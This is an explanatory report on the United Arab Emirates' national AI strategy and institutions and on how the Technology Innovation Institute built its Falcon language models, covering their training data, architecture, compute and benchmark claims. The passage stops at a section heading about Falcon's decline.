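# The United Arab Emirates' rise in AI: the Falcon models, state investment and what they show about national AI ambitions

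## The national AI plan and the bodies set up to carry it out, 2017–2022

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a small, wealthy federation on the Persian Gulf. In 2017 its government announced that it aimed to become one of the world's leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and it has since spent at least tens of billions of dollars on this goal. Its institutes have produced several families of language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best known, Falcon, led a widely watched ranking of freely downloadable models in 2023 and then fell far behind. Over the same years the country became a large investor in American AI companies and a major site for data centres full of American chips.

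### A federation preparing for life after oil

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. Abu Dhabi has nearly all of the oil and therefore most of the money. Dubai has little oil and lives on trade, air traffic, tourism and property. By custom, the ruler of Abu Dhabi is the federation's president and the ruler of Dubai is its prime minister. This split matters for AI policy because the two emirates did quite different parts of the work. *United Arab Emirates* (2026), a country report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes a federal absolute monarchy with no significant move towards democracy. No elected body can delay a spending decision, which partly explains how quickly the state later invested in AI.

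The country has about 11 million people and an economy of $509 billion, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*, a US government publication for exporters. Some 89% of residents are expatriates, according to *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. (Google paid for the study and the UAE embassy funds other work at the same centre, so its praise for Emirati policy calls for some caution.) That leaves perhaps 1.2 million citizens, so any plan that needs thousands of engineers has to bring most of them in from abroad.

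Non-oil sectors make up 77.3% of the UAE's economy, up from 69% five years earlier, and the government wants 80%, according to Gulf News' *AI is national sovereignty like defence or cybersecurity*. But oil still fills the funds that pay for the state's large investments, and officials want a replacement before demand falls. They have consistently presented AI as that replacement. At a Dubai conference in October 2026, Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, still argued that the country could sell intelligence to the world where it used to sell energy, as Abigael (2026) reported in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*.

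### The minister and the 2031 strategy

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the country's first AI strategy in October 2017. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes it as the first of its kind in the world, although Canada and China had both published national AI plans earlier that year. In a cabinet reshuffle on 19 October, covered in the Saudi Gazette's *Sheikh Mohammed reshuffles UAE Cabinet* (2017), Sheikh Mohammed made the 27-year-old Omar Al Olama minister of state for artificial intelligence. No other government had such a post. Al Olama's brief grew in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. He was still in office in October 2026,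 when Christou (2026) reported his views on autonomous weapons in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*.

Al Olama's office then wrote the *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, the longer document that most people mean by the Emirati plan. Ray and colleagues date it to 2017, as many accounts do, but it refers to a 2018 summer camp as past and a 2019 summit as still to come, so the office must have finished it between the two. The strategy aims to make the UAE one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, but adds that this does not mean leading in every technology.

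The strategy has eight objectives: to build a reputation as a destination for AI, use AI in priority sectors, develop an ecosystem of AI firms, adopt AI in government services, attract and train people, bring in world-class research, provide data and "supporting infrastructure", and govern the technology well. The priority sectors are energy, logistics, tourism, health care and cybersecurity. The strategy is mostly a plan for using AI, with the country as a test bed for products that foreign firms would bring. Even the "supporting infrastructure" consists of shared and secure data sets. The strategy contains nothing about the chips, large models or giant data centres for which the country later became known in the field.

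The national AI plan acknowledged that the country had little research to build on. The UAE ranked 35th in the world for research investment, full-time researchers made up 0.19% of its population against 0.42% in the United States, and it had "not yet established a strong academic tradition". The plan proposed modest remedies: visits from leading professors, a "virtual" institute to link existing research groups, and extra AI training for a third of science and engineering graduates (about 2,000 students a year). It cited Britain's Alan Turing Institute as an example of coordination without the cost of founding a new institution, but within two years Abu Dhabi had founded two new institutions.

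### What the targets are, and what they are not

Nearly every account repeats the figure of AED 335 billion, or about $91 billion. Ray and colleagues call it a target. American scholars who toured the country in late 2024 wrote *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The paper in effect also treats the figure as a target, reporting it as the amount AI will contribute to the economy by 2031.

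The UAE government calculated the AED 335 billion figure differently. Its analysts used the national accounts to estimate how much more each industry could produce with the technology of the day, assuming that automation "happens to the full extent it can" everywhere. Together, the gains came to a 26% increase in output. The figure was therefore an upper limit on what the economy could gain from automation with that technology, rather than a budget. The only sizeable sum of Emirati public money in the document is an AED 2 billion fund for local innovators of all kinds. The figure is no longer much of an upper limit, because the analysts were working before language models could write usable paragraphs or software.

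The same document includes a second estimate that is easy to confuse with the first. It comes from the consultancy PwC, whose *US$320 billion by 2030?* forecast that AI would add close to 14% to the UAE's GDP in 2030, the largest relative gain in the Middle East. PwC's press release gives the exact share as 13.6%, and Khaleej Times gave the sum as $96 billion, or AED 353 billion. PwC's economists estimated how much AI would raise labour productivity in each industry and how much consumers would gain from better products, then fed both into a model of the whole economy. They warned that the result counts only AI's upward effect, with everything else held constant, and may never appear in actual growth figures. The strategy calls it "almost a coincidence" that the two totals were so close, given how different the methods were. Al Olama later presented PwC's forecast as the government's own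 expectation, telling an audience that AI would provide 14% of GDP by 2030, according to Economy Middle East's *AI to contribute 14 percent to UAE's GDP by 2030*.

The least well-supported figure is 20% for AI's share of the economy. Emirati strategists told the CSIS scholars that they wanted AI to supply 20% of non-oil GDP by 2031, and Rasheed's *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy*, in Gulf News, gave the figure as 20% of GDP by the same year. The 2031 strategy has no such target. In April 2022 the cabinet approved a strategy for the digital economy. The Dubai Media Office's official account, *UAE Cabinet approves establishment of UAE Council for Digital Economy*, gives its target as doubling the digital economy's share of GDP from 9.7% to 19.4% within ten years. Sheikh Mohammed rounded the target when he announced it. In The National's (2022) version, he spoke of 20% of the non-oil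 economy, and in the Dubai Media Office's version, of raising the sector's contribution to GDP "by 20 percent". The two versions differ from each other and from the approved target. The digital economy made up 9.7% of GDP and 11.7% of non-oil GDP in 2022, and at that ratio 19.4% of GDP would be about 23% of non-oil GDP.

The digital target was probably reported as an AI target because Al Olama, the AI minister, chairs the council in charge of it, and because the dates match. The digital economy is far larger than AI, and the cabinet had not yet settled what it included. Defining the term was one of the new strategy's tasks. Officials may have a separate, unpublished goal for AI, since senior people told the scholars about an AI target in private. Without a published AI goal, the 20% is best read as a goal for the digital economy.

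### Who does what

The UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which Al Olama chairs, oversees the strategy. The minister, the strategy and the council are federal, but Abu Dhabi built the laboratories and companies under its own laws and with its own money.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the government laboratory that makes the Falcon models, is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE, created the council by Law No. 14 of 2020, according to ASPIRE, another arm of the council. TII's board first met in August 2020, and scientists from around the world had joined within two months, according to The National (2020). The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, wanted technologies with practical uses, and TII was to do applied research in several fields, including AI.

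Abu Dhabi announced the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in 2019, and it took its first students at the start of 2021. The UAE Embassy's *Forging the Future of AI Together* (2024), a brochure for American readers, describes it as the world's first graduate school devoted to AI. It partly addressed the shortage described in the strategy, because a university can recruit foreign professors and students in a way that a virtual institute cannot. It later built its own models under the name K2.

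G42, founded in 2018 as Group 42, is a company with close ties to the state. It sells cloud computing and AI services and owns businesses in health care and other fields. In 2021 the American investment firm Silver Lake invested about $800 million for a minority stake. The CSIS scholars describe G42 as a national champion whose leadership is deeply interwoven with the government. They also cite reports that it absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled cybersecurity firm that dissolved after a scandal over hacking and surveillance in 2019. That history, together with G42's early investments in Chinese technology companies, made American officials wary of it. From 2021 G42 owned 60% of Khazna, which builds and leases out data centres. The state telecoms company e& owned the other 40% until it sold its stake in early 2025.

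Most of the capital comes from sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's surplus, in this case from oil. Mubadala, the most important Abu Dhabi fund for technology, was investing in computing long before the AI plan, chiefly through GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer. In March 2024 the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council launched MGX, an investment company for AI, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Abu Dhabi set up the council under the emirate's own Law No. 3 of 2024 to direct AI policy and investment, although the embassy describes it as the UAE's council.

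Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the current president, connects most of these organisations. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) identifies him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser. He chairs G42 and heads MGX. Al Bayan's *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026) confirms that he also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, with Abu Dhabi's crown prince as his deputy. The CSIS scholars put the wealth he directs at a reported $1.5 trillion, and Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) adds that he handles strategic ties with the United States. TII is somewhat separate, because the 2020 law attached its parent council to Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet.

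Al Olama is the public face of Emirati AI policy, but Sheikh Tahnoun is much closer to the money and the chips. His motives are harder to document. A foreign official told the scholars that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to be able to do any human job before long, and regards this as a revolution in both economics and national security. This account is second-hand, and Sheikh Tahnoun had said nothing of the kind in public, but such a belief would explain the scale of the later spending better than the strategy does.

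### Noor, and the terms needed to follow the rest

TII released its first large language model, Noor (Arabic for "light"), in April 2022. The Technology Innovation Institute (2022) presented it as the largest Arabic language model in the world, with 10 billion parameters and uses in summarising text, chatbots and personalised marketing. TII built it with LightOn, which MultiLingual's *NOOR, the new largest NLP model for the Arabic language* identifies as a Paris-based specialist in very large models. Arabic was a sensible choice because it has several hundred million speakers but far less digitised text than English, and the big American laboratories were paying it little attention. With a foreign partner's help, a laboratory less than two years old could lead the world in Arabic at a size that would have drawn no notice in English, where OpenAI's GPT-3 had reached 175 billion parameters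 in 2020.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are short words or fragments of words, and in English they average about three-quarters of a word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large amount of text, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right answers more probable. More parameters let a model store more and finer patterns, if there is enough text to learn them from. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a model of Noor's size fills about 20 gigabytes.

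Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this process takes, and it is the best single measure of how serious an attempt at a model was. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of one forward pass through the model, to make the guess, and one backward pass, to work out the corrections. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on, for illustration, a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² operations. AI chips do very many such operations at once, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. Its H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A single H100 would need almost five years for this job, and a thousand would need less than two days. This is why only those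 with access to thousands of chips can train large models.

Data centre builders measure size in electric power because power and cooling limit how many chips a building can hold. An H100 with its share of servers, networking and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs about 700 of them and one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) about 700,000. Newer chips each draw more power but do much more computing per watt. Press releases do not always make clear whether the gigawatts they cite are already working or only announced.

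Anyone may download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A model is fully open if the developer also publishes the training data and code, so that others could in principle repeat the training. Users of a closed model can only send requests to the company that controls it. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, and most of them are closed.

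An export licence is the US government's permission to ship controlled goods to a particular buyer abroad. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the factories that make them depend on American tools, so the US government can require a licence even for chips that never enter the United States. It can also attach conditions to the licence. Because people can use a chip remotely from another country, these conditions tend to cover who may use the chips and how the operator protects them, as well as where they are located.

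### Five tests of success

A goal like "a leading nation in AI" is too vague to check. The official targets are mostly about GDP, which takes years to measure and never cleanly isolates AI's contribution. Five narrower tests are more useful, and a country can pass some while failing others.

Investment is the easiest form of progress to claim. The government publishes no total for Emirati AI investment, so the CSIS scholars could say only that it runs to "many tens (to possibly low hundreds) of billions of dollars". The important questions are how much money was spent, as distinct from the larger sums announced, and whether it went into the UAE or into companies elsewhere.

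Domestic computing power means the megawatts of data-centre capacity and the chips that are installed and working in the UAE. Who uses them also matters. A data centre that serves an American tenant brings the country rent and makes it more important, but does little to increase what its own researchers can train.

Judging the quality of the country's own models requires comparing them with the best open and closed models of the same month and taking training compute into account. Leading a ranking means less when the strongest laboratories ignore it. Noor did set a record for Arabic, but few others were competing for it.

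The 2031 strategy was mainly about using AI in the economy. Evidence of that use includes the share of people and firms using AI tools, the services ministries have automated and, in time, productivity. The AED 335 billion target also relates to this use, and the 2026 figures will be needed to judge whether the country is on course to meet it.

Independence from foreign permission is the hardest of the five. Some governments call it sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build, run and control without another state's consent. At the Gitex technology fair in Dubai, the Emirati minister Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri put AI on a level with defence as a matter of national sovereignty, according to Gulf News. If Washington stopped issuing licences, existing chips and downloaded models would keep working, but the chips wear out and become outdated within a few years, and no Emirati factory can replace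 them.

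## How Falcon was built and came to lead open models, 2022–2023

TII started a much larger project within months of releasing Noor. Its engineers began writing the software in August 2022 and training in December, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By September 2023, TII had published three Falcon models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes the work in unusual detail for the time, including ideas that failed, so outsiders can follow most of the steps.

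TII trained Falcon mostly on English text, with a small share of German, French, Spanish and other European languages, and the team warned that the models were unlikely to work well outside these. Unlike Noor, TII's Arabic model, Falcon put the institute in direct competition with Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text (tokens) | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
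| Training compute (petaflop-days) | 730 | 2,800 | 43,500 |
| Nvidia A100 chips | 384 | 384 | up to 4,096 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | TII's own |

### Text from the open web

The first problem was finding enough text. Researchers at DeepMind had shown in 2022 that developers get the most from a given amount of compute by increasing parameters and text together. By their formula, a model the size of GPT-3 needed at least 3.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and the largest public English collections held only a little more than that.

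Most developers also believed that web pages alone made poor training material, so they mixed in "curated" sources such as books, scientific papers and forum conversations. The Pile, the most popular public collection, took only 18% of its text from general web pages. But curated sources are small and each needs its own handling, so a team that wanted trillions of tokens had to use web pages or train on the same text many times.

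*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team cleaned web pages to make training data. They began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back more than a decade. They first discarded pages based on their addresses alone, using a list of 4.6 million fraudulent or adult sites and a score for suspicious words. They then extracted the main text of each remaining page, without menus or advertisements. Finally, they identified the language of each document and removed those not in English, about half of them, which left 48%.

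The team next used simple rules to remove pages that repeated themselves, had odd lengths or contained too many symbols, which caught most machine-made spam. The software also deleted single lines such as "3 likes" counters, and dropped the whole page if these made up more than 5% of it. That left 23% of the original documents. The team chose not to use a trained model to judge quality, because such a model can add its own biases about whose writing counts as good.

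In the last stage, the team removed duplicates much more strictly than its predecessors had. A method called MinHash gave each document a numerical fingerprint, nearly identical for documents with nearly the same wording, so that software could drop the copies. A second pass cut any run of more than 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere. Repeated text leads models to memorise, and it harms larger models more. Earlier research suggested that a hundred copies of a passage could harm a model with one billion parameters, and that even a few might harm one with 175 billion. After the second pass, about 12% of Common Crawl remained, or roughly five trillion tokens of English, of which TII published 600 billion.

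To test whether the cleaning worked, Penedo and colleagues trained identical one-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens from each of several collections and averaged each model's accuracy on six language tests. The model trained on The Pile scored 53.4%, compared with 52.7% for uncleaned web text, 54.3% for filtered text and 56.2% for RefinedWeb, which was both filtered and deduplicated. With three billion parameters, RefinedWeb still led The Pile, by 59.8% to 57.9%. Chance differences between runs were about 0.7 points, so the lead over The Pile is probably real. RefinedWeb's lead over C4, an older web collection, was half a point or less and is probably due to chance.

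Larger models gave a similar result. The team's seven-billion-parameter model, trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, averaged 55.3% on a set of common tests, against 53.7% for the GPT-3 model of about the same size. Almazrouei and colleagues then replaced 1% to 100% of the web text with books, technical papers or conversations. No mixture produced a significant gain, and the models got worse when books or technical text made up more than half of the data.

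These results are good evidence for a fairly narrow claim, because the models were small and the tests covered only common sense, reading and simple science questions. The team expected models trained on web text to do badly at programming, which it did not test. Falcon's later scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, were also weaker than its other results, and the team suspected that the large share of web text was to blame. Still, the basic method lasted. Guilherme Penedo, RefinedWeb's first author, moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, where Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues released a 15-trillion-token web collection. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that this collection trained better models than other open data.

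Falcon's final training mixture was 84% web text, 6% books, 5% conversations, 3% computer code and 2% technical writing, with no data repeated. The share of code was small partly because the team's improved method for collecting it was ready only after training had started, and they did not change the mixture. They eventually had about a trillion tokens of code, and later recommended training on far more of it than they had used for Falcon.

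### A design that is cheap to run

Falcon is a transformer, the standard design for language models since 2017, and its architecture closely follows that of Google's PaLM. Text passes through a stack of layers, 80 in Falcon-180B. In each layer, an attention step lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step processes each token by itself.

In the attention step, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and averages their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. It does this in parallel in many "heads" (232 in Falcon-180B), which can pick up different relationships.

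While writing, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so that it need not compute them again. The size of this store is:

memory = 2 × layers × tokens × sets of keys and values × numbers per head × bytes per number

If each of the 232 heads had its own keys and values, storing them for a text of 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) would take 2 × 80 × 2,048 × 232 × 64 × 2 bytes, or about 10 gigabytes. An operator serving many users at once would need that much for each of them.

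With multiquery attention, which a Google researcher proposed in 2019, all heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the store of keys and values to about 40 megabytes, but the model loses some accuracy. TII used eight sets in Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B, a variant the team called multigroup attention, and Falcon-180B needs about 335 megabytes as a result. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (Carolan, Fennelly and Smeaton, 2024) describes this as a compromise that runs faster than full attention and keeps more detail than a single shared set. Other researchers arrived at the same idea at about the same time.

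The team chose eight sets of keys and values because a server holds eight chips. Each chip handles an eighth of the attention heads and has its own set, so it does not have to fetch keys and values from another chip. In trials with three-billion-parameter models, a single set lowered the average score from 54.4% with full attention to 52.7%, while eight sets did as well as full attention, at 54.6%. Falcon-7B has only one set, which the team later suspected was too few for such a small model.

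Falcon also runs its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel. In the original transformer, the feed-forward step works on the output of the attention step, so chips that share a layer have to stop and combine their partial results after each one. In Falcon, both steps start from the same input, so the chips combine results only once per layer. The idea came from GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, and Falcon's team measured no loss of accuracy from it.

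Falcon's design saved memory and time, but it did not make the model better at answering questions. The model's quality came mainly from its training data. Trained on the same text, a one-billion-parameter model with Falcon's design scored 56.6%, slightly below the 57.8% of a GPT-3-style model, and the team attributed most of the difference to the Falcon-style model having fewer parameters. Switching the training text to RefinedWeb added two points.

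### Training on Amazon's chips

TII trained Falcon on chips rented from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Falcon-180B used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. The team chose the version with 40 gigabytes of memory because it was cheaper and easier to get. According to AWS, the data processing for Falcon-40B also ran on its service.

The weak point was the network between the servers. The best clusters of the time connected each A100 at 200 gigabits per second, while TII's connected each at 50. Network speed matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip and must be split across many that constantly exchange results. During training each parameter takes up 20 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its latest correction, and sixteen for the records that the training algorithm keeps. For Falcon-180B that comes to 3,600 gigabytes, or the full memory of 90 chips.

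Existing open software did not suit this hardware, so Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow wrote their own, called Gigatron. It divides the work in three ways:

- The eight chips in a server each take a slice of every layer. This needs the most communication, and it stays on the fast links inside the server.
- Eight servers form a pipeline, in which each one handles ten of the 80 layers and passes its results on. Together these 64 chips hold one copy of the model.
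- Sixty-four copies read different text at the same time and then average their corrections, which makes 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 chips.

Gigatron also spreads the sixteen bytes of records across the 64 copies, so each copy needs only 4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bytes per parameter. This cuts the memory needed per copy from 3,600 gigabytes to 765, which about 20 chips can hold, and leaves the rest of their memory for calculation. To reduce traffic along the pipeline, each chip sends only an eighth of the results, and the receiving server reassembles them over its fast internal links. Amazon did not tell customers which machines were close to each other, so the engineers measured the connections and placed the work accordingly.

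Breakdowns were routine because one day on 4,096 chips adds up to more than 11 years of use for a single chip. Most faults were in the chips' memory, and the engineers ran test calculations each time training started to find them. Sometimes the model's error rate jumped, and the team went back to the last good copy and skipped a billion tokens of training data.

The software was an engineering achievement because it let a new laboratory train a very large model without a specialised supercomputer. TII trained Falcon, the UAE's best-known model, on American chips rented from an American company rather than in its own data centre. Falcon is therefore not evidence of domestic computing power, and TII could train it only as long as that company was willing to rent it the chips.

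### The size, length and cost of the run

The rule of thumb for training compute gives, for Falcon-180B:

6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Almazrouei and colleagues report that training Falcon-180B took 43,500 petaflop-days of compute, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day. OpenAI's GPT-3 had nearly as many parameters but was trained on a twelfth of the text, so it took about a twelfth of the compute.

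The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) puts the training run at about 7 million GPU hours. This fits with the compute, since it implies that each chip averaged about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a high but believable rate of roughly half an A100's theoretical peak. If all 4,096 chips had worked from the first day, the run would have lasted about 1,700 hours, or 71 days, but it must have taken longer because the engineers added chips along the way. Training of the whole series began in December 2022 and ended in the first half of 2023.

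TII has not said what it paid. The database company Pinecone estimated in September 2023 that renting eight A100s of the same type cost about $20,000 a month, or about $3.40 per chip per hour. At that price, 7 million chip-hours would cost around $24 million. Customers that rent thousands of chips for months usually get large discounts, so the true figure may be closer to $10 million or $15 million. These estimates leave out salaries, experiments and the two smaller models, which together took less than a tenth as much compute. Falcon made the UAE famous in AI for very little money compared with what the country later spent on the field.

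Falcon-180B's training compute was also enough to bring it fairly close to the frontier. GPT-4 allegedly took four to five times as much, according to Almazrouei and colleagues, who relied on leaks because OpenAI had published no figure. That would put GPT-4 at about 1.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The gap in compute is far greater in 2026. The leading developers don't publish their compute figures, so any comparison has to start from the hardware. At realistic speeds, the H100s in a one-gigawatt data centre would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, nearly 600 times the compute of Falcon-180B. The largest actual runs may well be several times smaller, because companies divide their chips among many jobs, though newer chips do more with each watt. Either way, a laboratory can no longer get within a factor of five of the leaders by renting a few thousand chips.

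### First place among open models

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard was the most widely watched comparison of open models in 2023. It ran the same tests on any model with public weights and ranked the models by average score. Falcon-40B took first place soon after its release that spring. It narrowly beat LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers in February, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Falcon Ascends*.

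The ranking was less reliable than it looked, because small differences in how a program words the questions or counts the answers can change a model's score a great deal. That year, Hugging Face staff publicly explained why the leaderboard's MMLU scores for LLaMA and other models differed so much from published ones. Julien Launay, one of Falcon's lead developers, co-wrote the explanation.

Falcon-180B came out on 6 September 2023, and TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) announced that the model ranked first among open-access models. Its lead was small. KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt Falcon 180B is Here* (2023) gives it 68.74 points, against 67.35 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It also ranked first only among pretrained models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. TII mentioned this on its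 *Falcon 180B* page but not in the headline of its announcement.

TII was proud of having used four times as much compute as Meta had for Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives a ratio of 4.5. That is a lot of extra compute for 1.4 points. Falcon-180B also needs about two and a half times as much memory as Llama 2, so most users had little reason to choose it. The small gain may be partly because Meta had gone further in training smaller models for longer, which take less compute to run. Almazrouei and colleagues later recommended also training future models on much more text for their size.

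### The claim to be among the world's three best models

The Falcon team's claims went beyond the leaderboard. Almazrouei and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, Falcon-180B was one of the world's three best language models, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. TII's website ranked it just behind GPT-4 and level with PaLM 2 Large, both closed models.

Falcon-180B averaged 77.1% on sixteen classic language tests, and Google's PaLM 2 Large averaged 77.5%. According to press reports, PaLM 2 Large had about twice as many parameters. Falcon did better at common-sense questions but clearly worse at deciding whether one statement follows from another, where it scored about 58% against 68%. The Falcon team left out a few of Google's tests because it had not built them into its own software.

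The team compared Falcon with GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on four tests for which OpenAI had reported results: MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC. HellaSwag asks for the sensible ending to a short passage, Winogrande asks which person or thing an ambiguous sentence refers to, and ARC asks school science questions. A separate comparison used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

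| Test (% correct) | GPT-3.5 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 35.4 | 67.0 |

On ARC, Falcon was given two worked examples before each question and the other models 25, which if anything put Falcon at a disadvantage. The team concluded that Falcon-180B stood between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That is true of the first four rows, but its lead over GPT-3.5 on MMLU is only 0.6 points, and it was well behind GPT-3.5 on programming. An overall ranking that included code could easily have put GPT-3.5 ahead.

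The wording of the questions also affected the results. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Almazrouei and colleagues report 76.4% for Falcon-180B and 60.2% for Llama 2. Falcon scored 76.4% when the prompt listed the possible answers, but 47.6% without the list. The team published both figures and tried to match other developers' methods where it knew them. But many developers did not publish their prompts, so some of the gaps between models may be due only to differences in method.

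The bigger weakness of the comparison is what it left out. "The Falcon Series of Open Language Models" mentions Claude as a widely used assistant but includes no results for it. Anthropic had released Claude 2 in July 2023 and reported that it solved 71% of the HumanEval problems, twice Falcon's share, though this is not quite a fair comparison because Claude 2 had already been trained for chat. The paper also included no tests on long documents, because Falcon had trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, and hardly any tests of how useful people found its answers. This last gap matters because, when 15 people rated answers from several versions of Falcon-40B in the team's own trial, they gave the lowest ratings to the version that did best on a standard language benchmark.

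"One of the three best" is therefore a reasonable guess at how Falcon-180B ranked on traditional English tests among models that had only been pretrained, but it is not a sound ranking of the models people were using in late 2023. The more modest claim that Falcon-180B was the strongest open-weight model of its month has much better support, though newer open models soon passed it.

### How open Falcon was

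Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model without paying. This was attractive in mid-2023 because Meta had limited the first LLaMA to research. Falcon-180B had TII's own licence, which allowed commercial use but imposed an acceptable-use policy. In a Hugging Face discussion, users complained that they would also have to obey any later changes to that policy, which could affect products already built on the model. One user thought the model was suitable only for hobby projects, but too demanding to run for them. It needed eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs to run at normal precision.

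None of the three models was fully open. TII published about an eighth of RefinedWeb's English text and did not release Gigatron, so other researchers could study the training method but not repeat the training. TII still disclosed more than most laboratories with a model of this size. The two papers describe the data mixture, the settings and the mistakes. RefinedWeb has probably been at least as useful to other researchers as the models.

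### The people who built it

On its website, TII calls Falcon-40B the first "home-grown" open-source model released with its weights for research and commercial use. TII funded and directed the work, but much of the Falcon team came from LightOn, the Paris company with which it had built Noor. The RefinedWeb paper lists five of its nine authors under LightOn and four under TII. The later Falcon paper lists all 14 of its authors under TII, including the same five.

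Five of 14 is a minimum count of people from abroad, because the papers list employers, not nationalities, and TII also recruited permanent staff internationally. The five did much of the central work. The Falcon paper credits Pannier, Hesslow and Launay, all from LightOn, with running the training itself. Two of them wrote Gigatron, and Penedo, also from LightOn, is listed first among those who built the web data. Launay shared the leadership with TII researchers Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah. According to *Julien Launay*, a short biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, he worked for LightOn from 2019 to 2023 and for TII from 2022 to 2023, so the two jobs overlapped.

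French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week* reports that several members of the LightOn group left for Hugging Face's Amsterdam office in the summer of 2023, at about the time TII was preparing to release Falcon-180B, and left again that autumn to start their own company, Adaptive ML. The company helps businesses adjust open models using feedback from their customers and staff. Four of its six founders, Launay, Pannier, Hesslow and Alessandro Cappelli, co-wrote both Falcon papers. A fifth, Axel Marmet, had also worked at LightOn and on Falcon. The sixth, Olivier Cruchant, was an Amazon engineer whom the Falcon team had thanked for helping it reach 4,096 chips.

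In March 2024 Adaptive, which had nine employees, announced $20 million in funding led by the venture capital firm Index Ventures, according to Kahn (2024) in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million*. It had offices in Paris and New York. With Penedo at Hugging Face, all five LightOn authors had left the project within about a year of the first training run. TII kept the models, data and code, but no longer had any of the three people who had run the training.

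## How Falcon fell behind and turned to small and Arabic models, 2024–2026

Falcon led the open models for only a few months. When Falcon-40B took first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard in May 2023, TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) called Hugging Face the world's "definitive independent verifier" of AI models. In April 2025 Falcon did not rank in the leaderboard's top 500, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*. By then TII had stopped competing to build the largest open model and was releasing small ones, increasingly for Arabic.

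### How much the fall in rank means

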